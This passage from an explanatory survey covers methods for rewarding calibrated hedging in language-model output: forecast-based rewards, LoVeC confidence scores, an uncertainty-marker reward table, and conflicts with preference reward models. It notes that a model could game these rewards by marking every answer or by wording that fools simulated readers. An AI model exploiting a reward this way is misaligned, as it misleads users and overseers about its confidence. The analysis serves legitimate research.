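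A reward based on readers' forecasts also avoids the problem with pairwise labels described earlier, in which unhedged statements win most comparisons whenever a model is right more than half the time. The reward depends on how far wrong the forecasts are, so it can favour a hedge that would lose most of those comparisons.

Human forecasts are expensive, so Band and colleagues trained the model with simulated readers and evaluated it with people. The model's passages improved the calibration of people's forecasts, and accuracy was comparable to or better than that of models trained for factuality alone. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and to biographies, which the model was not trained to write. The method still needs questions with known answers, but the passage can be open-ended. The simulated readers also have to respond to hedges as people do, or the model will learn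 wording that improves the simulated forecasts but not people's.

Later methods mostly attach explicit confidence signals to the text. LoVeC, a 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning to add a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. The scores show which claims are doubtful, but the sentences can stay as assertive as before. Meyer and colleagues describe LoVeC as the method closest to their biography test.

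Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker for uncertainty into its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact. The rewards follow the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed for hedges:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

With these values, using the marker increases the expected reward when the chance of being right is below 2.0 / (1.5 + 2.0), or 57%. The trained model answered 28.5% of questions correctly across six datasets. At that accuracy, a model that could not tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones would receive an average reward of about 1.0 by marking every answer and about 0 by marking none. A weak model could therefore increase its reward by marking every answer once, and the extra penalty for using the marker more than twice in one answer would not discourage this.

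The model did not go that far. The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so many errors stayed unmarked. Accuracy rose from 17.7% before training, but the share of responses that ended with a properly formatted answer also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, so part of the gain probably came from formatting. The marker is mainly meant to signal to other software when to look something up, and a developer would still have to turn it into wording for readers.

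A reward for calibrated prose could also conflict with an ordinary reward model. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, the RLCR formula scores a hedge that readers take as 60% confidence 0.16 higher than a plain statement. If training also uses a reward model that scores hedges 0.41 lower, the plain statement earns more reward unless the calibration reward is weighted more than two and a half times as heavily as the reward model. The experiments with RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and ConfTuner included no preference reward model, so they did not test this conflict.
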